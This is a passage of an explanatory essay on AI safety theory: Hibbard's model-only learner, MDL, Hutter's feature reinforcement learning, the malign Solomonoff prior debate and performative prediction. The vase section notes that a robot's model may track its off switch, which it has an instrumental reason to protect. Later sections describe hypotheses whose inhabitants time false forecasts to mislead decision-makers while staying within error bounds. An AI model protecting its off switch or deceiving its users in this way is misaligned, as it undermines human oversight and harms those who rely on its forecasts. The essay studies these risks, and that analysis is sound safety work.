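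In this example the learner at least ends up with the better of its two candidates. But Poland and Hutter cite work by Peter Grünwald and John Langford showing that MDL can fail dramatically without the assumption that the truth is in the class. Hutter also challenges the claim that MDL, unlike Bayesian methods, works even when the truth is outside the class. He says one can certainly use MDL there, but the question is whether it is any good. Both methods can do well if some candidate is close enough to the truth.

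The obvious remedy is to use a larger class of models. Poland and Hutter recommend this in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, because the larger the class, the weaker the assumption that it contains the true model. For the largest class they consider, they assume only that a computable process, possibly involving chance, generates the data. Hibbard uses a smaller class, in which each program has limited memory, but he argues that this is enough for a universe that can hold only a finite amount of information.

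The assumption is then quite plausible but less useful. A program that models the whole world would be very long. If it took a million bits, the MDL bound would be a number with about 300,000 digits. The bound for the mixture would be only about 693,000, but nobody could compute the mixture. An engineer who wants a working learner has to restrict the class to a size that a computer can search, and will almost certainly exclude the true environment.

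### The lever nobody pulled

A learner can be wrong about actions that nobody has tried, even if its model class contains the true model of the environment and it has unlimited data.

For example, a control panel might have three levers, a, b and c. The surrogates have pulled a and b thousands of times, but nobody has ever pulled c. Two programs make identical predictions about a and b. The first, which is 40 bits long, predicts that c works like a and slightly raises the power supply. The second, which is 43 bits long, predicts that c blacks out the district.

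Since c never appears in the history, both programs give the observations the same probability. Only their priors differ, and the prior from Hibbard's book makes the shorter program 2³ = 8 times as probable as the other. This ratio stays the same however many times the agent pulls the other levers. λ(h) is the first program, so the learner predicts that c is safe.

This answer comes entirely from the prior. The first program is shorter because it can reuse its description of a, but the panel's designers had no reason to make the lever with the shortest description the safest. In a programming language with a ready-made command for cutting the power, the second program might be shorter, and the learner would then report from the same evidence that c causes a blackout.

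If these are the only two candidates, a mixture gives the blackout a 1 in 9 chance. That number is no better founded, but a reader could tell from it that the question is open, which they could not tell from the report of a single program.

None of this contradicts Hutter's theorem. When he applies it to reinforcement learning, he fixes a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and assumes that the true environment is in the class. He then proves that MDL's predictions converge to the true ones along the sequence of actions the policy produces. MDL's estimate of the policy's future reward also converges to the true value. Hutter warns that the result is "weaker than it may appear". An agent that follows whichever policy looks best in the model will often do badly, because it doesn't explore enough to find out where the model is wrong. He also explains, for a simpler setting with finitely many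 possible inputs, that an input which occurs only finitely often plays no role in the limit. So a lever that the surrogates pull three times and then leave alone may be little better than one they never touch.

Leike distinguishes on-policy learning, where an agent learns the value of the policy it is following, from off-policy learning, where it follows one policy and learns the value of another. The fixed-policy theorem covers on-policy learning. Hibbard's design needs off-policy learning, because the second agent will act differently from the surrogates.

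The same limitation appears with finite data in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a fixed log of someone else's actions. *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bounds the average squared error of a fitted model, and the bound shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the amount of data. The average is weighted by how often the policy that gathered the data visited each combination of state and action. Suppose the average squared error is 0.0001. An action that makes up one visit in a hundred could have a squared error of 0.01, which means a probability that is wrong by 0.1. For an action that makes up one visit in ten thousand, the model could be completely wrong, and an action with no visits doesn't enter the average.

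The second agent in Hibbard's design depends on such untried cases even before it acts. It relies on the modelled people's ratings of simulated futures, but the history may contain nobody who has explored one. Two programs could both fit everything people have said and done so far, yet predict different ratings for a future unlike anything those people have seen. The choice between these two accounts of what people value would then depend on the prior.

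In the panel example, a second agent that wants slightly more power and has a report of the first program will pull c. One of the surrogates could have found out beforehand which program is true with a single pull, but if the second program is true, that pull would have blacked out the district.

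## What does a feature-based model keep, and what does it leave out?

Hutter's feature reinforcement learning models only the parts of the history that help to predict reward, so it doesn't have to search for a program of the whole world. Such a model needs much less data and computation, but it may omit things that people care about if the reward doesn't depend on them.

### Choosing a feature map

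The method starts with a set of candidate feature maps. Each map Φ replaces the long record of actions, observations and rewards with a compact record of actions, states and rewards. Ideally the compact record behaves like a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Computers can plan quickly in a small MDP.

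To compare maps, Hutter counts the bits it would take to store the states and rewards, given the actions. For a sequence of n symbols of m different kinds, the code length is

CL = n × H + ((m − 1)/2) × log₂ n

where H is the entropy, the average number of bits per symbol. It is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a symbol that never changes. The second term pays for storing how often each symbol occurs. Hutter applies the formula separately to the states that follow each combination of state and action, and to the rewards that follow each combination of state, action and next state. The total, plus an optional penalty for complicated maps, is the cost of the map, and the cheapest map wins.

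If a map has too few states, the rewards look random and take many bits to encode, but with too many states, the states themselves take many bits. If the map keeps the entire history, the agent never visits the same state twice, so it can learn nothing from the counts.

In Hutter's own example the observations are fair coin flips, 0 or 1, and the reward is twice the previous observation plus the current one. His formulas give these costs for maps that keep the last few observations:

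| Observations kept | States | Cost after 16 steps | Cost after 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 38 bits | 137 bits |
| 1 | 2 | 44 bits | 148 bits |
| 2 | 4 | 40 bits | 112 bits |
| 3 | 8 | 56 bits | 184 bits |

The reward depends on two observations. After 64 steps, the method selects the map that keeps two observations, but after 16 steps it selects one that keeps none. With a short record, the method can therefore drop even observations that determine the reward.

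Once it has a map, the agent estimates the MDP's probabilities from its counts, works out which action leads to the most reward, and takes it. As new data come in, it looks for a map that scores better by splitting a state in two or merging two states.

Hutter leaves the code for the observations out of the cost because they matter only as a means of predicting reward. He considers it an advantage that the agent never has to model everything its camera shows. He points out that small details of an image are irrelevant when driving a car but make a huge difference to the price of a painting that might be a copy.

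### Making reward count for more

Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning in Practice*, gave the two codes different weights:

Cost = α × CL(states given actions) + (1 − α) × CL(rewards given states and actions)

A small α puts most of the weight on predicting reward. To see the effect, take Hutter's example again, with the observations

0 0 0 0 1 0 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 0

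The first two observations give the starting state, which leaves 16 steps. Each of the four possible rewards occurs four times.

- A map that keeps nothing has no states to code. Each reward takes 2 bits, and storing the frequencies takes another 6, so the rewards take 38 bits.
- A map that keeps two observations has four states. The agent leaves each state four times, and two next states are equally common. That takes 4 bits, plus 3 for the frequencies, so the four states take 28 bits. The rewards are now certain, and only their frequencies need storing. There are eight different transitions at 1.5 bits each, which makes 12 bits.

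With α = 0.5, the weighted total is 19 for the first map and 20 for the second, so the agent picks the first and discards the observations. With α = 0.1, the totals are 34.2 and 13.6, so the agent picks the second and keeps them. Nguyen and colleagues also multiply the bits for storing frequencies by a second weight, β, because these bits can dominate the total when data are scarce. They set both weights to 0.1 in their experiments.

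A low α can also favour a useless feature. Suppose the reward repeats a coin flip. Remembering the flip doesn't help to predict the next one. Yet over 16 balanced flips with α = 0.1, a map that records the flip is preferred because it scores 5.5, lower than the 16.2 for a map that ignores it.

### The 2011 experiments

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on four small tasks. Their program took 5,000 random actions and then searched context trees for a map that scored well. These trees define the state by the most recent actions and observations, and use older ones only in some cases. The program ran ten searches in parallel, which sometimes exchanged results. Some searches accepted worse maps more readily than others. The program then estimated an MDP and continued to learn as it acted.

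| Task | Why the agent needs a memory | States found |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 grid | The observations give no clue to its position | 34 |
| Tiger | One clue about the tiger is too unreliable | 39 |
| Cheese maze | Some cells look the same | 43 |
| Kuhn poker, with three cards | It must combine its card with the opponent's bet | 89 |

In the tiger task, the agent chooses between two doors. One hides gold, which earns 10 points, and the other hides a tiger, which loses 100. Each time the agent listens, it loses 1 point and has an 85 per cent chance of hearing the right answer. An agent that listens once and opens a door loses 7.5 points on average. If it listens twice and hears the same answer both times, the answer is right about 97 per cent of the time, and opening the door gains about 6.7 points on average. The program learned to listen twice, and a third time if the answers differed.

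The feature-based program did better overall than U-tree and active-LZ, two of the three context-tree programs it was compared with, although U-tree also solved the grid and eventually earned a positive reward in the tiger task. On the grid, the feature-based program found the best policy after its 5,000 random actions, while active-LZ had not found it after 50,000 steps.

The third comparison program, MC-AIXI-CTW, approximates AIXI with a Bayes mixture of context trees. The feature-based program performed about as well, though it was slightly behind at first in the cheese maze, and it finished in minutes while MC-AIXI-CTW took hours. Using a single model instead of a mixture therefore reduced performance little on these tasks. But all four tasks need only a short memory, and the researchers averaged ten runs without reporting error bars. Exploring with 5,000 random switching commands would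 also be unacceptable on a real electricity grid.

### From states to networks

The largest of these models has 89 states, and each fact added to a model multiplies its number of states. Hutter expected this problem in *Feature Markov Decision Processes* (2008), his first short account of the method, where he described plain MDPs as "conveniently simple (but impractical)".

Hutter's companion article, *Feature Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2008), replaces the single state with a list of features. In a dynamic Bayesian network, the next value of each feature depends on the action and on the current values of a few features, called its parents. With m yes-or-no features, the network can describe 2ᵐ states without a separate entry for each.

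His example is a vacuum robot with two rooms to clean, each of which gets dirty again after three days. The robot can see only the room it is in, so it has to remember when it last cleaned the other one. Three features are enough to model this. One is the robot's position, and the other two are counters that record the days since each room was cleaned, up to three. The position has two possible values and each counter has four, which gives 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 states. A house with ten rooms would have about ten million states but only eleven features, and the rule for updating each room's counter would need only that counter and the robot's position.

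The cost now also depends on the choice of parents, and finding the best choice is generally hard. Finding good features is harder still, and Hutter says it "remains an art".

### What the theorems guarantee

Hutter and Sunehag (2010), in *Consistency of Feature Markov Processes*, proved that choosing the map with the shortest code length can lead to the right model. They assume a finite set of maps, each of which depends on a limited number of recent steps, and a data source of the same kind. The source must also be ergodic, meaning that it can always get from any state to any other. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, the method eventually chooses only maps whose estimated models converge to the best one. The theorem puts no bound on how long this takes.

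For an agent that acts, the theorem also requires that the frequency of each action in each state converge. Because it assumes an ergodic environment, which has no traps, it doesn't cover a power grid whose main transformer can burn out permanently, whereas Hutter's theorem for whole models does.

The theorem for acting agents guarantees the right model only for the rewards. Hutter and Sunehag warn that the method may ignore other observations if they help for only a limited number of steps, because the benefit disappears in the long-run average. For example, it could ignore a notice about a single power cut next Tuesday.

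A map can be useful even if its states do not form a Markov process. In *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, Hutter (2014) defines Q*(h, a) as the highest total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a after history h. If a map merges two histories only when their Q* values differ by at most ε for every action, the agent can build a small MDP by averaging over the histories in each state. If it follows the best policy in that MDP, its expected discounted reward is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² below the highest possible, where γ is the discount factor.

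Such a map exists for every environment, and the limit on how many states it needs doesn't depend on the environment's complexity. With two actions, rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and a permitted loss of 1 out of a maximum of 10, nine million states are always enough. But building the map in this way requires Q*, and anyone who knows Q* already knows the best action. Hutter suggests that a learner could search a rich set of candidates for a suitable map, though in 2014 he still listed finding a learning algorithm with guarantees as an open problem.

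Merging histories only because they share the same best action can go wrong. In Hutter's counterexample, the first action gives a reward of 1/6 in a poor situation and 1 in a rich one, while the second gives 0 and 1/2. The first action always gives the higher immediate reward, but it always leads to the poor situation, whereas the second leads to the rich one half the time. In the long run, the first action therefore averages 1/6 per step and the second 1/4. Merging the two situations makes the second action look better, even for an agent that cares only about its next reward.

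These results limit prediction error or lost reward, but none of them guarantees safety. An agent can stay within all of these limits and still damage something that has no effect on its reward.

### The vase in the hall

Imagine a robot that carries parcels through a hall, past a table with a vase on it. The robot gets a reward of 1 for taking a short cut and 0 for going the long way round. If the vase is whole, the short cut breaks it half the time. If a trip starts with the vase broken, there is a one in four chance that somebody replaces it before the trip ends. The vase never affects the reward.

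Suppose the robot makes 400 trips and chooses its route at random, and that everything happens as often as its probability suggests. One map has a single state and ignores the vase. The other has two states, "whole" and "broken". The formulas of Nguyen and colleagues give these code lengths in bits, rounded to one decimal place:

| | Ignores the vase | Tracks the vase |
|---|---|---|
| States | 0 | 275.5 |
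| Rewards | 7.6 | 19.8 |
| Hutter's cost (states plus rewards) | 7.6 | 295.4 |
| Weighted cost, α = β = 0.1 | 0.7 | 28.1 |
| Pictures of the vase | 389.4 | 19.8 |
| States, rewards and pictures | 397.1 | 315.2 |

The robot should ignore the vase under either of the costs that leave out the pictures, because tracking it takes bits and makes the rewards no easier to predict. More data strengthen the case for ignoring it, since each further trip adds about two-thirds of a bit to Hutter's cost for the map that tracks the vase. Hutter also proposed an improved cost that counts only the bits for the rewards and the model's parameters. This cost also favours ignoring the vase, because tracking it adds about 17 bits of parameters.

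The chosen map tracks the vase if the cost also covers what the robot sees. Suppose a camera shows the vase after every trip, and the cost includes a code for these pictures, calculated in the same way as the code for rewards. The map that ignores the vase then needs more bits to encode the pictures, because it has no record of whether the vase was already broken. The map that tracks the vase has a total cost about 82 bits lower.

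Hutter and Sunehag consider having the learner predict everything it observes and letting the user then pick out the part that matters. They say the drawback is that the states may become unnecessarily complicated. A real camera also records sunlight, dust and people walking by, and the learner would have to model those too. If the camera never pointed at the table, the learner would have no reason to track the vase, even though it predicted everything the camera recorded.

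The model could also keep the vase if breaking it affected the reward indirectly, for example if the pieces punctured the robot's wheels. Or the designers could subtract points for breaking it, but then they would have to think of every such object in advance. In the original example, each action has exactly the same Q* value whether the vase is whole or broken. Under Hutter's 2014 theorem, the model can therefore merge the two states without any error, and the robot loses no reward by forgetting the vase.

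Including the vase in the model does not protect it if the reward stays the same, because the robot will still take the short cut. The information becomes useful when someone else reads the model or when the designers change the reward. An engineer could see from the larger model that the short cut breaks vases and add a penalty, and the robot could immediately plan a route around the vase. A robot with the smaller model would first need a new map that includes the vase.

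A model chosen to minimise the cost might well keep a feature for the robot's off switch. Switching the robot off stops its rewards, so a history with enough shutdowns would give the learner a reason to track the switch. The model could then include the switch, which the robot has an instrumental reason to protect, but leave out the object its owner wants to protect.

### Why Hibbard prefers programs

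Hibbard's model-only learner has no reward to use in choosing features, and its score covers every observation. Over the robot's 400 trips, a program that tracks the vase would encode the pictures in about 120 fewer bits than one that doesn't. With the prior from Hibbard's book, the learner would choose the program that tracks the vase if the rule for the vase made that program less than about 120 bits longer. With the prior from the 2012 paper, the limit would be about 60 bits.

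Hibbard cites feature-based models as a practical option, but prefers programs because their parts can share common logic. Hutter estimates the probabilities for each feature separately, so in the vacuum robot example, his network has to learn from scratch how room B gets dirty, even though room A gets dirty in the same way. A program can contain the rule once and apply it to every room, including one the robot has never cleaned. This would be a considerable advantage in a model of human values, since much of what hurts one person also hurts others, and the history may contain very little about some people.

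Feature maps are practical because a computer can find good ones, at least for small tasks. Hibbard's argument would also apply to a learner that only found and reported the best-scoring map for a finished history, provided that the search was exact. It doesn't cover Hutter's full agent, which also plans and acts. If the reporting learner chose its map by reward, the map it accurately reported could still leave out how the owner felt about the vase, which is the kind of fact Hibbard's second agent would need.

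## Can a hypothesis inside the learner distort its predictions?

Programs can describe far more than feature maps can. A short program can contain the laws of a whole world and run it for billions of years, and intelligent beings might develop there. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that such beings could influence anyone who makes predictions with the Solomonoff prior, by making their world's output match the observed data and then changing it when a false forecast would serve them. People who accept this argument call the prior "malign".

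*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) sets out the argument at length, along with the main objections. Most of the debate has taken place on the online forum LessWrong, where the index page *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten posts from 2018 to 2025. The argument remains informal, and its supporters and critics mostly disagree about quantities that nobody has measured.

### From a short program to a false forecast

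Xu begins with an example of how the shortest program for a task can work in a strange way. The example is a version of the Python language in which programmers must type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. Python's exec command runs quoted text as a program, so the shortest way to write almost any long program in the new language is to type exec with each letter repeated ten times and put an ordinary Python program in quotation marks. If the new language had safety features that Python lacks, these shortest programs would all bypass them.

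In the same way, the shortest program that reproduces an electricity grid's meter readings might go through another world. The argument has four steps:

1. Some short programs run worlds in which reasoning beings develop.
2. Some of these beings work out that people elsewhere use the Solomonoff prior. They take control of whatever part of their world the program outputs, and make it match those people's data.
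3. Such a program is shorter than the honest one, which describes our own world and picks out the meters in it. It therefore starts with more weight.
4. At an important moment the beings change the output, so that people who trust it make the decision the beings want.

The definition of the prior supports part of the first step. The prior includes every program and ignores running time, so a world may take any number of steps to produce life. Xu estimates the length of such a program using Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. Hobbyists who compete to write the shortest code have written the game in as few as 6 bytes. Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for a rule about which cell to read and how often. The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and he gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The 8 bytes are a guess based on a 10-cell pattern that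 grows forever and, in a related game, a 12-cell pattern that copies itself, neither of which can reason.

The second step is all conjecture. The beings would have to care about universes they can never visit. They also can't see the output, so they would have to guess which part of their world the program reads. Xu suggests they would concentrate on the places easiest to describe, such as the cells near the starting pattern, and could use many places at once.

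The third step compares the lengths of the two programs. The honest program must specify the laws of our universe and the location of a few meters on one planet. The distorting program must specify the laws of its own world, a rule for reading it, and which of all possible records the beings there chose to imitate. It can be shorter only if the beings choose from a small set. Xu argues that they would, because they would imitate only records on which someone will base an important decision. He guesses that they would care about between one universe in a million and one in a billion, and about one decision in a thousand. Each halving of the options saves one bit, so under these guesses the restrictions save the distorting program 30 to 40 bits.

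That isn't enough to offset even a world that takes 128 bits to specify. The argument needs a larger saving, which might come from another of Xu's guesses. He thinks the data behind an important decision made with the Solomonoff prior would contain at least a megabyte of information showing that the prior was being used for such a decision. The beings' interest in these decisions might supply much of that information without lengthening the program. A megabyte is 8 million bits, more than 60,000 times the 128 needed. But the actual saving depends on how many sets of data like this there are. A reviewer of Xu's post complained that neither the argument nor the usual objections address this number, and without it the third step seems to be only a guess.

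In Xu's argument, the fourth step adds no length to the distorting program, because the program contains only the laws and starting point of a world, and the beings in that world think of the plan themselves. Extra bits would be needed if a programmer had to add an instruction such as "predict correctly until 3 January, then mislead" to the honest program.

### What a lead of ten bits allows

Suppose a distorting program is 10 bits shorter than the honest one. With the prior from Hibbard's book, it starts 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as probable. For a year, each meter reading has the same probability under both programs, so the ratio doesn't change.

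The grid's operator has to decide whether to start a reserve power station. The honest program predicts, with near certainty, that a main line will fail. The distorting program gives the failure a probability of 1/100, so the operator leaves the station off. The line fails, and the ratio drops to 1,024/100, or about 10 to 1 in favour of the distorting program. A learner that picks the most probable program will still use the distorting one for the next forecast, and will switch only after a second such failure.

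| | Distorting program's weight relative to the honest one | Chance of failure, most probable program | Chance of failure, mixture of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first failure | 1,024 | 1% | 1.1% |
| Before the second | about 10 | 1% | 9.8% |
| Before the third | about 0.1 | nearly 100% | 91% |

The prior from Hibbard's 2012 paper makes the problem worse, because a 10-bit difference gives the distorting program a lead of about a million to one. That program would still be slightly ahead after three failures, so the learner would also get the fourth forecast wrong.

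All of this is consistent with the theorems that limit a learner's total error. A forecast of 1 per cent for a nearly certain event adds about 2 to the total squared error. With a 20-bit honest program, the mixture's limit of about 14 allows seven such forecasts, and MDL's limit of about 22 million allows 11 million.

The theorems also don't limit when the errors occur. A forecaster who is off by 3 percentage points on each of a thousand quiet mornings has about the same total error as one who is perfect on 999 mornings and misses the failure on the other. The small errors are a nuisance at most, but missing the failure could black out a hospital.

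Two commenters argued about this under Cole Wyeth's (2025) post, *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. One trusted a version of Solomonoff's method that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time, because its total error has a similar limit. The other replied that a program with aims of its own could stay within that limit by choosing when to make false predictions, and offered perhaps $400 for a post showing otherwise. By the arithmetic above, the second commenter is right about the limit, but this doesn't settle whether a program with such aims would ever be in the lead.

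### Would more data remove the problem?

In a review of Xu's post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that, given enough data, Solomonoff's method predicts as well as the best program in any computable world, so beings who keep making false forecasts must eventually lose their influence. A designer could therefore collect a lot of data before asking the learner anything important. Wentworth conceded that nobody can compute how much data is enough. He also noted that the guarantee can fail when the data depend on the learner's own output.

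Another participant replied that the beings could save their false forecasts for important decisions on which the user gets no feedback. More ordinary data wouldn't expose them, just as another year of quiet readings wouldn't change the 1,024 to 1 ratio on the grid. Wentworth agreed that feedback was central, but he saw it as a matter of training data. He argued that if designers know the right answer for every kind of decision the beings could recognise, they can include those cases in the training data in advance. The reply was that designers also have to find those cases in advance, since the first mistake may be catastrophic. For example, an operator can't let the whole grid collapse to find out which program predicted it.

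Xu discusses several other objections, including that beings appear late in their world's history, while the simplest rules for reading a world start at the beginning. He reports Christiano's answer that the honest program has the same problem, because it must start reading at a particular camera and time. A late starting time also need not take many bits to specify, since some enormous numbers have very short descriptions.

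A more serious difficulty is the resources the beings would need. The prior does not penalise long running times, but the beings have to supply their own computers, and studying other universes in detail would take resources they could use for something they value. Xu replies that they only have to do this work once and may gain influence in many universes, and that in a world with abundant computing power it might take only a small share of their resources. He allows that the resources needed could rise steeply if the decision depended on fine details of history.

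Different beings also want different things, so their efforts might cancel out. But Xu thinks one simple world could dominate for any given programming language. Even if a hundred worlds had equal influence, each could act with a probability of 1 per cent and expect a hundredth of the gain. This would reduce each world's weight by a factor of 100, which is less than 7 bits. However, the worlds can't communicate, so each would have to trust the others to reason their way to the same arrangement.

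In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) objected to the second step. The Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, but everything inside a program is computable. The beings therefore can't calculate the prior or simulate anyone who uses it, so it is unclear how they could search for its users.

This rules out the literal version of the story. The beings might still reason roughly about people who use an approximation. However, *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that different versions of the exact prior converge as data accumulate, but computable approximations to it do not always do so. Beings who prepared for one approximation might therefore be badly wrong about another. The same result weakens Wentworth's defence, because a guarantee for the exact method may not hold for anything that people can run.

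### The learner's place in the world

In her review of Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment theorist, disagreed with his suggestion that the problem comes from the oddities of the Solomonoff prior. She argued that it could affect any powerful learner that favours simple explanations and judges each hypothesis by how well it predicts the learner's own observations. Each hypothesis then needs a bridge rule, which specifies where in the world those observations come from. The honest program's bridge rule has to pick out the grid's meters from everything else in the universe. The beings' program has a shorter bridge rule because they can put their imitation wherever is easiest to describe.

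Kosoy proposes stating hypotheses about the world directly, without bridge rules, which she thinks would remove the distorting programs' enormous advantage. A learner could then keep every program with a reasonable share of the weight and decline to answer when they disagree. In the ten-bit example, the honest program starts with about 0.1 per cent of the weight, so a learner that consulted every program above 0.01 per cent would notice the disagreement about the line. With a 30-bit disadvantage, the honest program's share would be about one in a billion. A threshold low enough to include it would also include so many poor programs that the learner might never answer. Another participant doubted that removing bridge rules would be enough, because the beings would still gain from concentrating on important decisions. Kosoy said she had no formal proof.

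David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, removed the prior from the argument almost completely. In his version, people ask a superintelligent oracle whether their president will later approve of going to war with hostile aliens or of surrendering to them. War is the better choice by any normal calculation. But the oracle reasons that advanced civilisations could easily run millions of simulations of an oracle at such a moment, so it is probably in one. It also estimates that most simulators have values closer to the aliens' than to ours, and would show it an approving president only if it recommended surrender. It therefore predicts that the president will approve of surrender.

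Matolcsi thinks the people's main mistake was to ask for a probability when they needed an expected value. Suppose the oracle puts the chance of being in a simulation at 99.9 per cent, and the decision matters a million times more in the real world than in a simulation. Weighted by importance, the real world counts about 1,000 times as much as the simulation, so the people should decide as if they live there. This is a good reply if the designers can choose the question, but it doesn't help a learner like Hibbard's, which ranks programs by probability regardless of what depends on the answer.

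Wyeth had long rejected Christiano's argument because he thought that if the prior gives simulators serious weight, perhaps we should too. In 2025 he partly changed his mind. People know that whatever predicts their world must be part of it, but Solomonoff's method doesn't include this assumption. Under its prior, the data could just as well come from inside a star. An honest hypothesis therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a machine on an inhabited planet. Simulators care only about decision-makers, so their hypothesis already implies most of that information.

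The answer then depends on whether it takes more bits to describe the simulators' world or to pick out our planet. Wyeth doesn't know, but he doubts that the simulators have a large advantage. The decision theorist Wei Dai had suggested to him that the simulators could run a trillion copies of our world, each with about as much weight as the original. But if a program has to specify one of the copies, doing so takes about 40 bits, which cancels the factor of a trillion.

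Wyeth also argues that simulators who interfere should lose weight over time. They would interfere at important moments, which he takes to be moments with short descriptions, and there are few of those. At most 2,047 moments can have a description of 10 bits or less, which is about one in 500 in a record of a million readings. Each important moment that passes without interference lowers the simulators' weight. Wei Dai answered that simulators can stop a simulation after interfering and start another from an untouched copy, which keeps up their total weight. Wyeth would treat all these copies as a single hypothesis with an unknown date of interference, which loses weight as possible dates pass without interference. He accepts that this could take many years.

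He sees no obvious logical flaw in the argument but thinks it relies on demanding assumptions about the simulators. Their world has to be simple and produce intelligent life fairly quickly, and they need huge computing resources and a strong wish to influence universes they can't reach. He guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". Matolcsi also doubts that any of this matters in the real world, at least in the medium term.

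### Penalising slow programs

A world that takes billions of years to produce its forecasters is a very slow way of predicting a meter. The obvious remedy is a prior that penalises running time. Schmidhuber (2002) had proposed one for other reasons. He objected that Solomonoff's prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, which doesn't fit our intuitive idea of simplicity. His alternative, the speed prior, depends on the fastest way of computing the data. Roughly, it adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

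penalty in bits = |q| + log₂(number of steps)

A distorting program that is 10 bits shorter than a competing program loses that advantage if it takes more than 1,024 times as many steps. Suppose the beings' world takes 10³⁰ steps and a rough local model of the grid takes 10¹². The extra steps count as about 60 bits against the distorting program, so the local model has an overall advantage of about 50 bits.

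But the speed prior also penalises an honest program that runs our universe from its beginning. One commenter on Wyeth's post thought that time limits would usually exclude our universe as a hypothesis and leave the learner with whatever shortcut its search found. His opponent was content with that, since most sciences also work with approximations.

A fast approximation may predict slightly worse than a slow program. The time penalty on the slow program is nearly fixed, so a small advantage on each reading can eventually outweigh it. If the slow program saves a hundredth of a bit per reading, it makes up a 50-bit deficit after 5,000 readings, which takes less than four days at one reading a minute. The slow program might be honest, or it might contain beings who have studied the grid in more detail than the local model captures. The speed prior therefore gives lasting protection only if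 some fast program predicts about as well as the slow ones.

Xu reports Evan Hubinger's argument that fast programs may be malign too. The quickest way to solve a problem may be to search for another program and run it, and the search may find one that has aims of its own. Xu also suggests choosing the programming language at random, using very precise historical data. Beings who couldn't predict the language wouldn't know whether their world was simple in it, and might not bother trying to influence the predictions. This would work only if our history took too much computation for them to simulate.

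### Hibbard's learner

The argument is consistent with Hibbard's proof. If a distorting program had the highest score, the learner would report it accurately and take no other action, as he proved. The question is whether such a program could score highest in his smaller class.

Hibbard limits each program's memory, but he wants a class of programs large enough to include our universe, and that class would also include smaller worlds with inhabitants. A tight limit could exclude inhabitants who had to run a complete copy of our universe, because they would need more memory than the honest program. But they might need only a rough model of the grid and its surroundings. His rule that every loop must have a fixed number of rounds does little to prevent long runs, since twelve nested loops of a thousand rounds each take 10³⁶ steps.

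His result about long-run frequencies doesn't rule out programs that distort predictions either. A program that makes one false forecast in ten million readings can still match the frequency of every pattern.

Because the learner reports a single program, a difference of one bit in length can determine its prediction. If the honest program is one bit shorter than the distorting one, the learner reports it and the distorting program has no influence, whereas a mixture of the two would lower the predicted chance of the line failing to 67 per cent. If the distorting program is one bit shorter, the learner reports that one, and the reader sees a 1 per cent chance of failure. A mixture would give 34 per cent, which is high enough that most operators would start the reserve station.

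The distorting program could also mislead people about actions nobody has tried, and it would lose no weight by doing so. A commenter on Wyeth's post raised the possibility of false predictions about choices that are unlikely to be made. On the control panel with three levers, the program could be right about every pull of a and b and wrong about c. An ordinary program can be wrong about c too, but only by accident. If the malign prior argument is right, the beings could choose which levers to misdescribe.

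Engineers can avoid all this by using a very small class of models. *Learning Universal Predictors* lists context tree weighting, the method behind MC-AIXI-CTW, as an approximation to Solomonoff's method. A context tree predicts the next symbol from the last few, so it cannot represent a world with inhabitants. It cannot represent the real electricity grid either, so the true model would not be among the hypotheses of a learner restricted to such trees.

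## What happens when the learner's reports change what it is modelling?

The proof about the model-only learner covers a single report, but Hibbard wants his second agent to keep relearning its model. Suppose the model-only learner did the same and published a new report every month.

The argument against misreporting still holds for each individual report, because the January report can't change the data up to January. But that report can change what happens in February, and the learner then fits its next model to the result. Even a series of correctly computed reports can push the world in a direction that nobody chose.

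### Two correct forecasts of a bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes a program's forecast, p, of the chance that depositors will rush to empty a certain bank this month. If p is below 0.5, depositors stay calm and the true chance of a run is 0.1. If p is 0.5 or more, many withdraw their money to be safe, and the true chance is 0.9. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) use a smoother version of this example in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*.

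Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are both exactly right, and both have an average squared error of 0.09. The depositors care a great deal which one the newspaper prints, but accuracy gives the program no basis for choosing between them.

If the program starts by giving a run a probability of 0.9, perhaps because of an unlucky spell before publication began, runs follow in nine months out of ten and the next model gives 0.9 again. The learner may also get the cause wrong. In one program, the bank is unsound whatever the newspaper prints, and in another, the forecasts cause the runs. Both fit the history equally well because it contains no months with a low forecast. The first program can leave out the newspaper, so it is probably shorter, and λ(h) would then model the runs as caused by the bank's unsoundness.

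People seem to adapt to predictions in this way. In an experiment described in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people repeatedly chose between taking one box or two while an AI predicted their choices. The AI followed a fixed policy, which the participants didn't know, and never updated its predictions. People's behaviour nevertheless came to depend on the policy, and the predictions became more accurate as a result. Anyone who looked only at the AI's record might have concluded that it was getting better at predicting.

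A stricter test of accuracy wouldn't necessarily help. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors whose predictions are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, even when the predictions influence those outcomes. Both bank forecasts would pass a test for this kind of indistinguishability.

### Retraining on the consequences

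*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its name in machine learning. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. The paper studies what happens when someone deploys a model, fits a new one to the resulting data and deploys that in turn.

When a model's reports change the data, a stable model is one that best fits the data it brings about, so retraining on that data returns the same model. An optimal model is one with the lowest average error when each model is tested on the data it brings about. The two can differ because an optimal model may reduce its error by making the world easier to predict.

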